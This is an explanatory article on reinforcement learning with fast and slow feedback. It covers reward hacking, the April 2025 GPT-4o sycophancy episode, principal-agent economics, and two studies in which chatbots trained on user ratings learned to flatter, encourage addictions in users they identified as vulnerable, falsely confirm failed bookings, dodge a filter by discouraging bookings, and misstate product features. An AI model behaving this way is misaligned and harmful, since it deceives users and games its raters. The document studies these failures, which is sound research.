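# Training AI on fast checks and slow judgements together

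## Why some feedback comes late, and the ways to combine it with fast feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output gets a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The rewards come from very different sources. A program can run a piece of code against tests in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was sound, and it may never become clear whether an argument in ethics is right.

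Fast feedback here means a score available within seconds or minutes of an output, so that training can use it at every step. Slow feedback means a judgement or outcome that arrives too late or costs too much for developers to get it for every output. Developers combine the two because a model trained on fast feedback alone learns whatever the fast check happens to measure, and a model that had to wait for slow feedback would barely learn. Combining them can correct what the model learns or distort it.

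### How a score changes a language model

A language model is a *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities. It takes in a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, and repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such policy. At each step the policy received 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic and wrote 16 answers to each, 512 in all. A program gave each answer a score, called its reward. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0, each correct answer counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then shifts the model's parameters (its internal numerical weights)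 to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen earn the same reward, each counts 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* points out that reinforcement learning reduces feedback to a single number, then has to find out what helped by correlating rewards with behaviour over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The number doesn't identify which sentence went wrong. Because training needs so many scored attempts, late scores slow it considerably.

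The stretch of behaviour whose rewards are added up for an update is an *episode*. For a chatbot it is usually one prompt and one answer, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. A system that works through a long task has longer episodes, and dividing the credit among the steps is then a problem of its own. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximize the expected reward:

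$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt drawn from a collection D, y is an output from the policy π_θ, R is the reward, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and outputs. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The formula includes only R, not the quality that people want, so the result depends heavily on where R comes from.

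One source of fast feedback is a *verifier*, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct and issues the reward, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), verifiers are attractive because a program returns the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost. A verifier can still be wrong. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier checked only the last part of each answer, so it gave full reward to answers with mistakes earlier on.

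The other common source is a *reward model*, a second model trained on past judgements to score new outputs immediately. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, after an earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better answer in each pair. A reward model is fast because it predicts the slow judgement, but its predictions contain errors. Its score is a *proxy reward*, which is any score used in training in place of the quality the designers want. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy learns to exploit the errors, earning high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming-contest problems.

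### Late is not the same as undecidable

How long a judgement takes is separate from whether any procedure can settle it, though the two are easily confused. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on which tasks AI training will master, lists "objective truth" and "fast to verify" as separate properties that make a task easy to train on. By "objective truth" he means that everyone agrees what a good solution is. He gives a novel diet as an example of something slow to verify. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

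A task is *verifiable* when a fixed procedure can decide whether an output is correct, however long the procedure takes. Four examples fill the four combinations:

| | A procedure settles it | No procedure settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement within seconds | Unit tests on a piece of code | A user's rating of advice |
| Judgement after a long wait | A forecast of next year's inflation | The worth of a philosophical argument |

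During training, unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one) and user ratings both arrive as numbers within seconds. A failed test shows that the code broke on that input, while a thumbs-up shows that the user liked the advice when reading it, before anyone had followed it.

The only difficulty in scoring an inflation forecast is waiting for a statistics office to publish the figure, which settles the matter barring revisions. For a philosophical argument, waiting brings more opinions but no correct answer to score against. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, puts ethical deliberation in this class and concludes that every reward there is a proxy, with a higher risk of reward hacking. Research can have the same problem. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a former OpenAI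 researcher asks what good alignment research is (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and concedes that there are often no trustworthy labels to train on. The speaker offers a partial workaround, which is to deliberately plant a flaw in an answer. The flawed version is most likely worse than the original, even when nobody knows how good the original was, so this gives a quick comparison to train on. The speaker warns, though, that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

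Neither property is fixed. Wei notes that work done beforehand can make checking faster, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or thorough tests for a coding problem. Many tasks are also only partly verifiable. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer must consist of three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A program can check each of these requirements, but not whether the three points are worth reading.

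Feedback can also be slow because it is expensive. An expert who needs an hour per answer would need 512 hours for a single update of DeepSeek's size. Hiring more experts would shorten the wait but not reduce the total cost.

### What a delay costs

If a training run made 1,000 updates one after another and each had to wait 30 days for its reward, the run would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years. Even with a one-day delay, it would take about two years and nine months. DeepSeek's run made 10,400 updates in about 198 hours, roughly one every 69 seconds. Delayed feedback is a practical concern, since Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that AI laboratories will turn to scientific and robotic tasks whose feedback takes hours or days as gains on the existing domains run out.

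The obvious remedy is to wait for many rewards at once. The figure of 82 years already assumes that the rewards for all 512 answers in an update arrive after the same 30-day wait. Overlapping the updates is harder, because each is supposed to learn from outputs of the policy that the previous update produced. Developers can break that rule by having the policy write new outputs every day and updating it daily with whichever rewards have just come in. After the first month, 1,000 updates then take about 1,000 days, but each reward concerns an output from a policy 30 updates old. At DeepSeek's pace, a 30-day delay would span nearly 38,000 updates, so the whole run would end before the first reward arrived.

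Late rewards can miss the current policy's faults because they judge the outputs of an older policy. For example, a policy might give vague financial advice in its first week and, by its fourth, precise advice that is wrong about tax. If the rewards for the first week's advice arrive in the fourth week, they penalize vagueness, which has already gone, and don't address the tax errors. A standard correction weights each old output by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, but it cannot supply a reward for an output that the old policy never wrote.

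Engineers have measured a milder form of this problem, which arises because long outputs take time to write and many training systems keep updating the model in the meantime. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and limited how many updates old an output could be. Early learning was slower when the limit was higher, most clearly at eight updates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that writes the outputs. The largest learning rate (the size of each parameter change) that kept training stable was roughly inversely proportional to that number, so doubling the interval roughly halved the safe step. The smaller steps therefore offset part of the time saved by writing and updating at once. Some unstable runs also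 improved for a while before they collapsed, which makes the damage easy to miss. Song, Xu and colleagues ran most settings only once.

Other results are more encouraging. In *DORA* (2026), outputs one update old passed the check 55.6% of the time, against 58.9% for fresh ones. The gap vanished when problems of equal difficulty were compared, because the older outputs were longer and harder problems take longer to answer. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses an algorithm built for old data, and its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.7% as the refresh interval grew from 8 updates to 128. A lag of tens of updates, perhaps a hundred or so, seems manageable with the right algorithm and some care. However, all four experiments computed the reward as soon as the output was finished, and none tested a lag close to thousands of updates.

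### Six ways of combining the signals

Since waiting is so costly, developers mostly arrange for the slow judgement to influence training without holding it up. In published recipes it often enters through a reward model that imitates it. There are six basic arrangements:

1. A weighted sum adds the scores, with a weight that sets how much each one counts. DeepSeek added a reward for correct answers and a reward for the required format with equal weight, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds to task accuracy a learned score for how far an output resembles human writing.
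2. Different prompts can carry different rewards. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), rule-based checkers score logic and code, while a reward model scores answers to open-ended prompts against a fixed reference answer.
3. Training can apply one reward after the other. The recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts with human preferences and goes on to instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering.
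4. A gate lets one signal count only if the output has passed the other. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an answer that passes the automatic check gains 1 point if its reward-model score beats a threshold for that prompt and loses 0.5 if it does not; for an answer that fails the check, the reward-model score changes nothing.
5. Slow labels can retrain the fast judge, which goes on scoring every output in the meantime. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) shows the mechanics, although its labels are automatic: after every 100 updates it retrains the judge on up to 2,000 pairs of the policy's own recent outputs.
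6. A provisional reward can stand until the real outcome arrives. The developers then correct the reward and train on the corrected figure.

Each arrangement has its own weaknesses. In a sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. If a correct answer earns 1 point and charm earns up to 2, a wrong answer with 1.5 points for charm outscores a correct one with 0.3. A gate prevents this, but it lets through every mistake the verifier makes, and it needs something checkable to gate on. *VeriGate* (2026), which uses a gate in training on reasoning problems, also criticizes the constant mix for adding another weight to tune.

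Giving each prompt its own reward avoids such trade-offs within a single answer. But all the prompts share the same parameters, so training on one kind can harm performance on another. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics alone, and its chat score fell from 37.9 to 37.0. Training on chat alone lowered its mathematics score from 53.5 to 51.6. Rewards applied in sequence interfere too. In the same work, later stages on chat and mathematics erased about a fifth of the model's gains from an earlier stage on instruction following. A better order might help, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that the best order depends on the model. DeepSeek used timing to reduce the risk of reward hacking from long exposure to the preference reward, which it added only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage.

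Retraining the judge avoids much of the delay, since a few late labels can inform the scores of many new outputs. Retraining takes computing power, which is one reason *DeepSeek-R1* gives for not using reward models on its reasoning tasks. It also needs labels from outside the training loop. When Dash and colleagues had a single model both write the answers and judge them, with no outside check on its judgements, it drifted towards approving almost everything, and its accuracy on a test of instruction following fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. A provisional reward is checked against the outcome itself, and it is the only one of the six methods designed to link that outcome to the particular output that led to it. By the time the outcome is known, the policy may have been updated thousands of times since it wrote that output.

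## Adding user ratings to the reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them far too readily. AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. OpenAI had trained the update with its existing rewards plus a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts by OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (end of April) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2).

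### What changed, and what the tests missed

OpenAI said in its May account that it trains its chat models with many reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The company says the weighting of these signals shapes how the finished model behaves. It did not publish the weights before or after the update.

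The April update combined several changes, including the new reward based on user ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't explain what that signal measures. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also thinks memory contributed in some cases.

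OpenAI had a sensible reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can rate advice before anyone has followed it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their complaints were more about tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

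The A/B test was also a weaker safeguard than it seemed. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how people use the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on thumbs ratings whether or not its answers have improved, so the test result was poor evidence that the new reward was harmless.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew there were problems with the model's behavior. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

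Some of the flattery was merely absurd, such as calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, which a user complained about on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*. Other answers were dangerous. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's effects.

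Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. In its April account, it had said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would replace a fast rating with a slower one from the same person, which could catch advice that people come to regret. But someone who still enjoys the flattery after three months would keep rating it highly.

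### What outsiders inferred

*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* includes a reaction from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher. He took OpenAI's May account to mean that the company had used a reward based on thumbs ratings for the first time, and he called any use of such data risky. He may be right that the reward was new, but the April account describes teaching models with thumbs ratings as normal practice, so OpenAI had perhaps used the data earlier in some other form. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a rival explanation, that a change in the system prompt caused the behaviour. OpenAI's emergency edit to the prompt shows that the prompt could soften the problem, but the company blames training.

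To separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, someone would have to retrain the model with everything except the new reward. OpenAI reports no such run, and nobody outside the company could have done it. The evidence therefore does not establish that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's early judgement was that they contributed, which is plausible given how a weighted reward works.

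### How a small change of weight can reverse behaviour

Suppose that a model can answer a question honestly or flatteringly, and that training scores each answer in two ways. On the fast rating, the honest answer gets 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. On a careful judgement, the honest answer gets 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. If the fast rating has weight w and the careful judgement has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

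$$R_{\text{honest}}=0.6w+0.8(1-w)=0.8-0.2w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}}=0.9w+0.5(1-w)=0.5+0.4w$$

| Weight on the fast rating | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Training favours honesty when w is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above, even though each judge's scores for the two answers stay the same. A developer can also cross that threshold without changing the careful judgement's own weight, because adding any new signal reduces the old signals' share of the total.

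The size of the gap between the totals may hardly matter, because algorithms like DeepSeek's divide by the spread of the rewards within each group. If eight of sixteen answers are honest and eight flattering, at w = 0.49 the totals are 0.702 and 0.696, and after the division each honest answer counts +1 and each flattering one −1. At w = 0.51 the signs reverse and the magnitudes stay the same. With real, noisy scores the reversal would be less sharp, but the division still makes a trivial difference in reward affect training as strongly as a large one.

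In an algorithm without that division, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model makes the switch gradual. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of flattery over honesty by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.6w-0.3}{\lambda}\right)$$

With λ = 0.1 and even odds of flattering at the start, a modest increase in w from 0.4 to 0.6 would still have a large effect, raising the share of the time the model flatters from about 35% to about 65%.

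The switching point also differs between questions. It equals the honest answer's lead on the careful judgement, divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on the rating. In the example both leads are 0.3. If the careful judge preferred the honest answer by only 0.1, the flattering answer would win once w passed 0.25, but if the preference were 0.6, w would have to pass 0.67. As the weight on ratings rises, sycophancy should spread from questions where it seems harmless to questions where it is plainly harmful. We cannot tell whether anything like this happened in GPT-4o without OpenAI's weights and scores.

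### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists studied the same problem in employees' pay long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the debate over whether tying teachers' pay to test scores would improve their teaching or lead them to neglect curiosity and clear writing and drill whatever is on the test.

In their model an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Effort has a private cost to the worker and benefits the employer. The employer can't see effort, only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The worker knows the pay scheme and chooses whatever suits him best. Take two tasks, with test preparation (task 1) measured and higher-order thinking (task 2) not measured at all. If the teacher does some of both,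 the best rate of pay for test results is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how the cost of extra effort on one task rises as the teacher does more of either task. The denominator reduces pay when the test is noisy (a large σ₁²) and the teacher dislikes risk (a large r). If the test is perfectly accurate, the denominator is 1 and only the numerator is left.

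The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking skills each additional unit of test preparation displaces. Suppose it is one half. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, the best rate of pay for test results is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If thinking skills are worth 2, the best rate is zero. If they are worth 3, it is negative, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation, even though it is useful and the test measures it perfectly. When doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, so rewarding test results increases both and the best rate goes up.

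Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any bonus does harm. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care he takes. Without care, the job is worth nothing. How hard the builder finds the job depends only on his total effort, and he is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Under that wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he divides it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality lets him earn more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, so care drops to zero. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because he would ignore the schedule and work less. The fixed wage is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

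The result depends on the builder doing decent work without a bonus. A builder who works only when paid by results would give the homeowner no care under either scheme. So weak incentives are best when the unmeasured task is important, the measured task takes effort away from it, and people would do a reasonable amount of both anyway.

### Adding a supervisor's judgement

Many employers reward hard-to-measure work by asking a supervisor to judge it. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy model pay that combines these judgements with objective measures. They mention Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, which paid its workers by the piece but in a typical year gave them half their income as a bonus for cooperation, innovation and dependability, as judged by management. Sears paid car mechanics according to the profits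 from the repairs that customers authorized, without using supervisors' judgements as a correction, and the mechanics misled customers into repairs they didn't need.

In the model, the firm can see the worker's true contribution, but no court could verify it. Everyone can see an objective measure, but it is distorted. On some days effort raises the measure more than it raises the contribution, and on other days less. The ratio of effort's effect on the measure to its effect on the contribution is μ. It averages 1, and the worker knows each day's value before deciding how hard to work. The firm pays a bonus b for the true contribution and a bonus β for the measure, in units where the ideal total incentive is 1. The worker responds to the combined incentive, b + μβ.

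Imagine that μ is 0 on half of all days and 2 on the other half. With β = 1 and no subjective bonus, the worker does nothing on the first kind of day and twice the ideal amount on the second. With β = 0.5 he still does nothing on the first kind but exactly the right amount on the second. The general formula for the best objective bonus is

$$\beta=\frac{1-b}{1+\operatorname{var}(\mu)}$$

Here the variance of μ is 1, so β should be 0.5 with no subjective bonus and 0.2 with b = 0.6. The distorted measure should get less weight when the careful judgement covers more.

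In the model, even a firm whose supervisor judges well may be unable to set b to 1 and drop the objective measure, because the worker has to trust the firm to pay. No court can enforce b, so the worker believes the promise only if breaking it would cost the firm more in future business than it saves today. A good objective measure can make the subjective bonus impossible, because a firm that could manage with the measure alone loses little by breaking its promise. But when the measure is too poor to support a profitable contract by itself, improving it makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger subjective bonus.

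### Distortion as an angle

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk is the noise in the measure, and distortion is the mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the employer wants. Distortion can be drawn as the angle between two arrows, one showing how much each kind of effort adds to what the employer wants and the other showing how much each adds to the measure.

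If effort on each task costs half its square and nobody minds risk, the best contract based on the measure achieves a share of the ideal surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. Suppose accuracy and tact are equally valuable, so the first arrow is (1, 1), but the measure rises only with tact, so the second is (0, 1). The angle is 45 degrees, and the best contract achieves half the ideal surplus. If the measure rises with tact and falls equally with accuracy, the second arrow is (−1, 1), the angle is 90 degrees, and no contract based on the measure is better than ignoring it.

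Ratings can correlate with quality even when the angle between what they reward and what OpenAI wanted is wide. Users probably give more thumbs-ups on easy questions, which the model also answers better, so ratings and quality could rise and fall together across millions of conversations. But training reinforces whatever change in the answers raises the rating, and that change might be flattery. The angle could therefore be wide even if, as OpenAI observed, a thumbs-down usually signals a real fault.

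### Where the comparison with workers breaks down

A language model doesn't earn a wage or have what economists call a cost of effort. It doesn't read a contract and work out how to profit from it, though training can produce a policy that looks as if the model had done so.

Models have limits of their own. Training on one kind of task can harm another, as the experiments with mathematics and chat showed. Training can also reinforce only what the model produces, so a kind of flattery that never appears in its outputs can't be rewarded. But the conflict often doesn't depend on limited capacity, because however much capacity a model has, its answer either tells the user that the business plan is bad or doesn't.

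The advice to keep incentives weak also has to be adapted for AI training. If an employer reduces a bonus from 10% of sales to 1%, the worker will care less about sales. But dividing every reward by ten changes nothing in an algorithm like DeepSeek's, because the group's standard deviation, which the algorithm divides by, shrinks by the same factor. The developer can instead weaken one signal relative to the others, or reduce the total amount of training. Leaving a model unchanged when it already behaves well is a rough counterpart to paying a fixed wage.

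Trust limits the subjective bonus in the model of Baker and colleagues, but it plays no part in training, where the reward takes effect whether or not anybody promised it. Careful judgement is limited there because it arrives late and is expensive. The formula for β still applies loosely, since a distorted rating does least damage when a better judgement already decides most of the reward. OpenAI's explanation describes the opposite change, in which the better judgement came to decide less of the reward.

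### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown what can happen when a model is trained on users' approval. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and other language models played the users. In each round, the model held conversations with these simulated users, who rated them. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

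The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and were of four kinds. Some users wanted a therapist's support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use. Others were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, wanted help with a booking, or asked about politics. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see that.

The model behaved almost entirely well at the start, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging addictions, agreeing with extreme political views and leaving out the risks of actions that users were considering. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. This earned good ratings because users rated the conversation before turning up at the hotel. Collecting ratings after the consequences are known would remove the reward for that lie.

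In this first set of runs, every simulated user was open to such tactics, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and Carroll's team therefore made most of the therapy users reward good advice, and only a minority reward the model for encouraging their habits. Even when the minority was 2%, the model learned to recognize these users from their profiles and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to spot, but the result held when the researchers removed that description.

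Average scores are bad at detecting this kind of behaviour. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. An A/B test based on average ratings would have the same weakness. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were similarly vulnerable, that would be 10 million people, but their experience would barely affect the overall average.

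Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in conventional safety data, which did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to use another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, and users may never complain about it.

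The same pattern appeared in another model family, Gemma-2, in versions with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers ran no trials with real people, partly because they had ethical concerns about exposing them to such a model, and they admit that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. For example, in the conversations about trying something harmful, simulated users who went ahead always had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.

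The experiment also differs from OpenAI's update in that Williams and colleagues trained their model on ratings alone, whereas GPT-4o's reward included other signals that counteracted them. This difference matters most for choosing a weight, because the experiment shows what a model learns from ratings alone, but not how large a share of the reward ratings must make up before the behaviour appears. Measuring that share takes controlled training runs in which only the mixture of signals changes.

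## Rating advice at once or after its consequences: the hindsight simulation experiments

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, asking for ratings after the trip would have removed the reward for false booking confirmations, but training would have had to wait. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this wait with a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before giving a rating. Models trained this way gave much more truthful shopping advice than models trained on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues also claim that the method works even if the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. This is true for errors that the advice causes, but not for errors that the simulator introduces.

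### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice at once has to guess how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the benefit that the rater expects the *foresight value*. The guess depends partly on the advice itself. For example, a customer who can't see a television's specifications has to rate the shop's chatbot based on what it said about them. The rating goes up if the chatbot finds the customer a better television, but also if it makes a bad one seem better. The *hindsight value* replaces the customer's guess with an outcome from a source that the advice can't influence.

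The formal definitions start with the benefit U of one course of events τ, from the end of the conversation at step k through N further steps:

$$U(\tau)=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

Here s is the state of the world, a is what the person does, θ is what the person cares about, r is the benefit at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. Let EU(s, z) be the average of U when the conversation ends with the world in state s and the person in state of mind z. The two values are then:

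$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight value, s comes from the person's beliefs b, which depend on z and therefore on the conversation. The hindsight value instead uses the simulator's beliefs P^W, which depend on the simulator's own information z^W. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt keeps these two sources separate. The person's state of mind still appears inside EU in both formulas, because advice is supposed to influence what people do.

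Suppose a customer insists on 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and the only television on sale has a 10% chance of offering it. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving is worth 0. If the chatbot admits the uncertainty, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the television has 8K, the customer is, say, 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value, based on that belief, is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the hindsight value, based on the actual odds, is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The lie therefore scores higher than honesty when rated immediately but lower when rated in hindsight.

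### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues simulated a shop with ten kinds of product, such as televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each product had a price and eight features, and its listing described each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could read the listing, but the customer could not see the features or, in some scenarios, the prices. A purchase that failed the customer's absolute requirement scored −1 in true utility, no purchase scored 0, and a purchase that met the requirement scored up to 1, depending on how good a buy it was.

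The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, if anything, and picked the store that had served it better. For each chatbot model, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. No human gave ratings during training, even in the runs meant to represent ordinary human feedback.

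In the immediate-feedback runs, the customer compared the stores right after the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, the customer first learned about the product it had bought, and with *oracle hindsight*, it got full information about outcomes. The researchers then trained the chatbots with two standard algorithms, DPO and PPO. DPO shifts a model directly towards the preferred answer in each pair. PPO first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to score new answers from the chatbot.

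In one published conversation, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one that qualifies, but can't see features or prices. In the chatbot's listing, option A has 8K and costs $1,860, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438. Option B has no stated resolution, can't play 3D films, and costs $1,010. The Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly said that A and C qualified. It then recommended B as the cheapest, claiming that B also had 8K and could play 3D films, and the customer bought B. The version trained with partial hindsight named A and C and recommended C, which the customer bought.

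If those two conversations form a training pair and are rated immediately, the store that claims to offer an 8K television for $1,010 looks better than the one that charges $1,438, so training reinforces the false claim. When they are rated in hindsight, the first customer already owns a television that fails the requirement, so the second store rates higher and training reinforces the accurate answer.

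Across 1,200 test scenarios, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback got an average normalized rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. Since only a failed purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Partial hindsight raised utility to 0.18 and lowered the rating to 0.41. DPO on immediate feedback did less damage, with a utility of −0.51, probably because PPO keeps generating new answers and so has more chances to produce ones that please the rater. The version of *RLHS* published at a computational linguistics conference (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports improvements in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

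Partial hindsight still allowed one form of deception. In another published conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, again as cheaply as possible. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said only A did, so the customer paid $180 more than necessary. The customer would later find that the racks adjusted and be satisfied, never learning that B had them too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices.

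Waiting for real outcomes wouldn't solve this either. Owning a dishwasher for a year teaches someone a lot about that model without showing them how the one they didn't buy would have performed. People who buy nothing learn even less, so a rating in hindsight may miss a chatbot that talks them out of a good purchase, as the booking assistant in the previous experiment learned to do.

### How people rated the two chatbots

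Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person did one of ten shopping scenarios with one of the two chatbots. They chose questions from a short menu, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

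| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI relied on in April 2025, would not have shown that the chatbot trained on immediate feedback was worse. Its immediate ratings were slightly higher, although the gap of 0.05 is well within chance for groups of this size. The researchers found no significant correlation between participants' immediate ratings and true utility for this chatbot, but they did find one for the other. So a question that was informative about one chatbot was nearly useless, with the same kind of participants, for judging a chatbot that had learned to score well on it.

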